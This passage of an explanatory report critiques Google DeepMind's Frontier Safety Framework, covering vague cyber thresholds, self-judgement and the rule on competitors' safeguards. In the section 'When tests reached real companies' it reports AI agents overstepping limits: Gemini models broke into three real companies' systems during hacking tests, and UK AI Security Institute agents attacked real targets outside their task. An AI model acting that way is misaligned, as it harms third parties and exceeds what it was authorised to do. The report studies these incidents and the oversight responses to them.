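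During this stage, Google also took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process, which gave officials a chance to examine the model before the public had it. But a voluntary process gives officials less power to stop a launch than a legal requirement would, and Google's participation alone doesn't show what they tested or found. Mills reported on 30 September that Google would widen access after more testing, starting with paying subscribers.

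### When tests reached real companies

Testing a model's hacking skills can cause harm. In September 2026 The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Gemini models had entered three companies' real systems during tests. Google confirmed this.

Other testers had similar problems. Britain's AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access during tests so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real targets outside their task. The institute called this one of several such incidents across the sector. Before resuming the tests, it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them.

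Breaking into the wrong system doesn't require evading oversight, so the Gemini case isn't evidence that a model had reached the tracked level for stealth. It does show a limit of capability tests, because a capture-the-flag score measures whether a model can break into a computer but not whether it will stay within the systems it has permission to attack. Google assessed Argon for "overreach", or going beyond what a user authorised, in a separate alignment assessment. For companies that let agents use their computers, that result may matter more than whether the model can solve one more hacking challenge.

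### Are the levels clear, and should Google judge itself?

Critics reasonably argue that the critical levels are vague. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack from 1% to 1.5%. The attack would clearly be severe, but expected harm rises by only $50 million a year. The framework gives no figure for deciding whether that is "additional expected harm at severe scale", so two careful assessors could disagree.

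The industry replies that a precise threshold would soon be out of date. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, which Google co-founded, calls clear cyber thresholds "inherently difficult" because new weaknesses keep appearing while people fix old ones. This is a good reason to update the tests often, but a weaker one for leaving out figures, since Google could publish a number and revise it with each version.

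In cyber tests, Gemini models kept crossing the alert threshold for at least eight months without Google finding that one had reached the critical level. The alert may have worked as intended, by giving plenty of warning. But people outside Google can't tell whether the models are still well below the critical level if they don't know what result would count as critical.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, identifies the main changes in the April 2026 version as earlier tracking of some risks and stronger security against misuse. Neither change gives anyone outside Google a role in the final decision. Google repeatedly leaves decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without naming its members, explaining how they vote or saying whether they are independent of the people who want to launch a model.

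Google acknowledges that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is young, and says it brings in outside experts where appropriate. Google knows its models better than anyone else and can test them throughout development. These are good reasons for it to do much of the testing, but they don't justify letting it alone decide whether the results are acceptable. An outside body could review the evidence confidentially, so Google would not have to publish details that might help an attacker.

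The rule on competitors is harder to judge. Google may accept weaker safeguards if another public model is equally capable and less well protected, because its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, since an attacker could use the other model instead. But if every company follows the rule, they can all weaken their safeguards to match the least careful one. Google responds that some protections work only if the whole industry adopts them. That is an argument for common rules that no company can relax because a rival has weaker safeguards.
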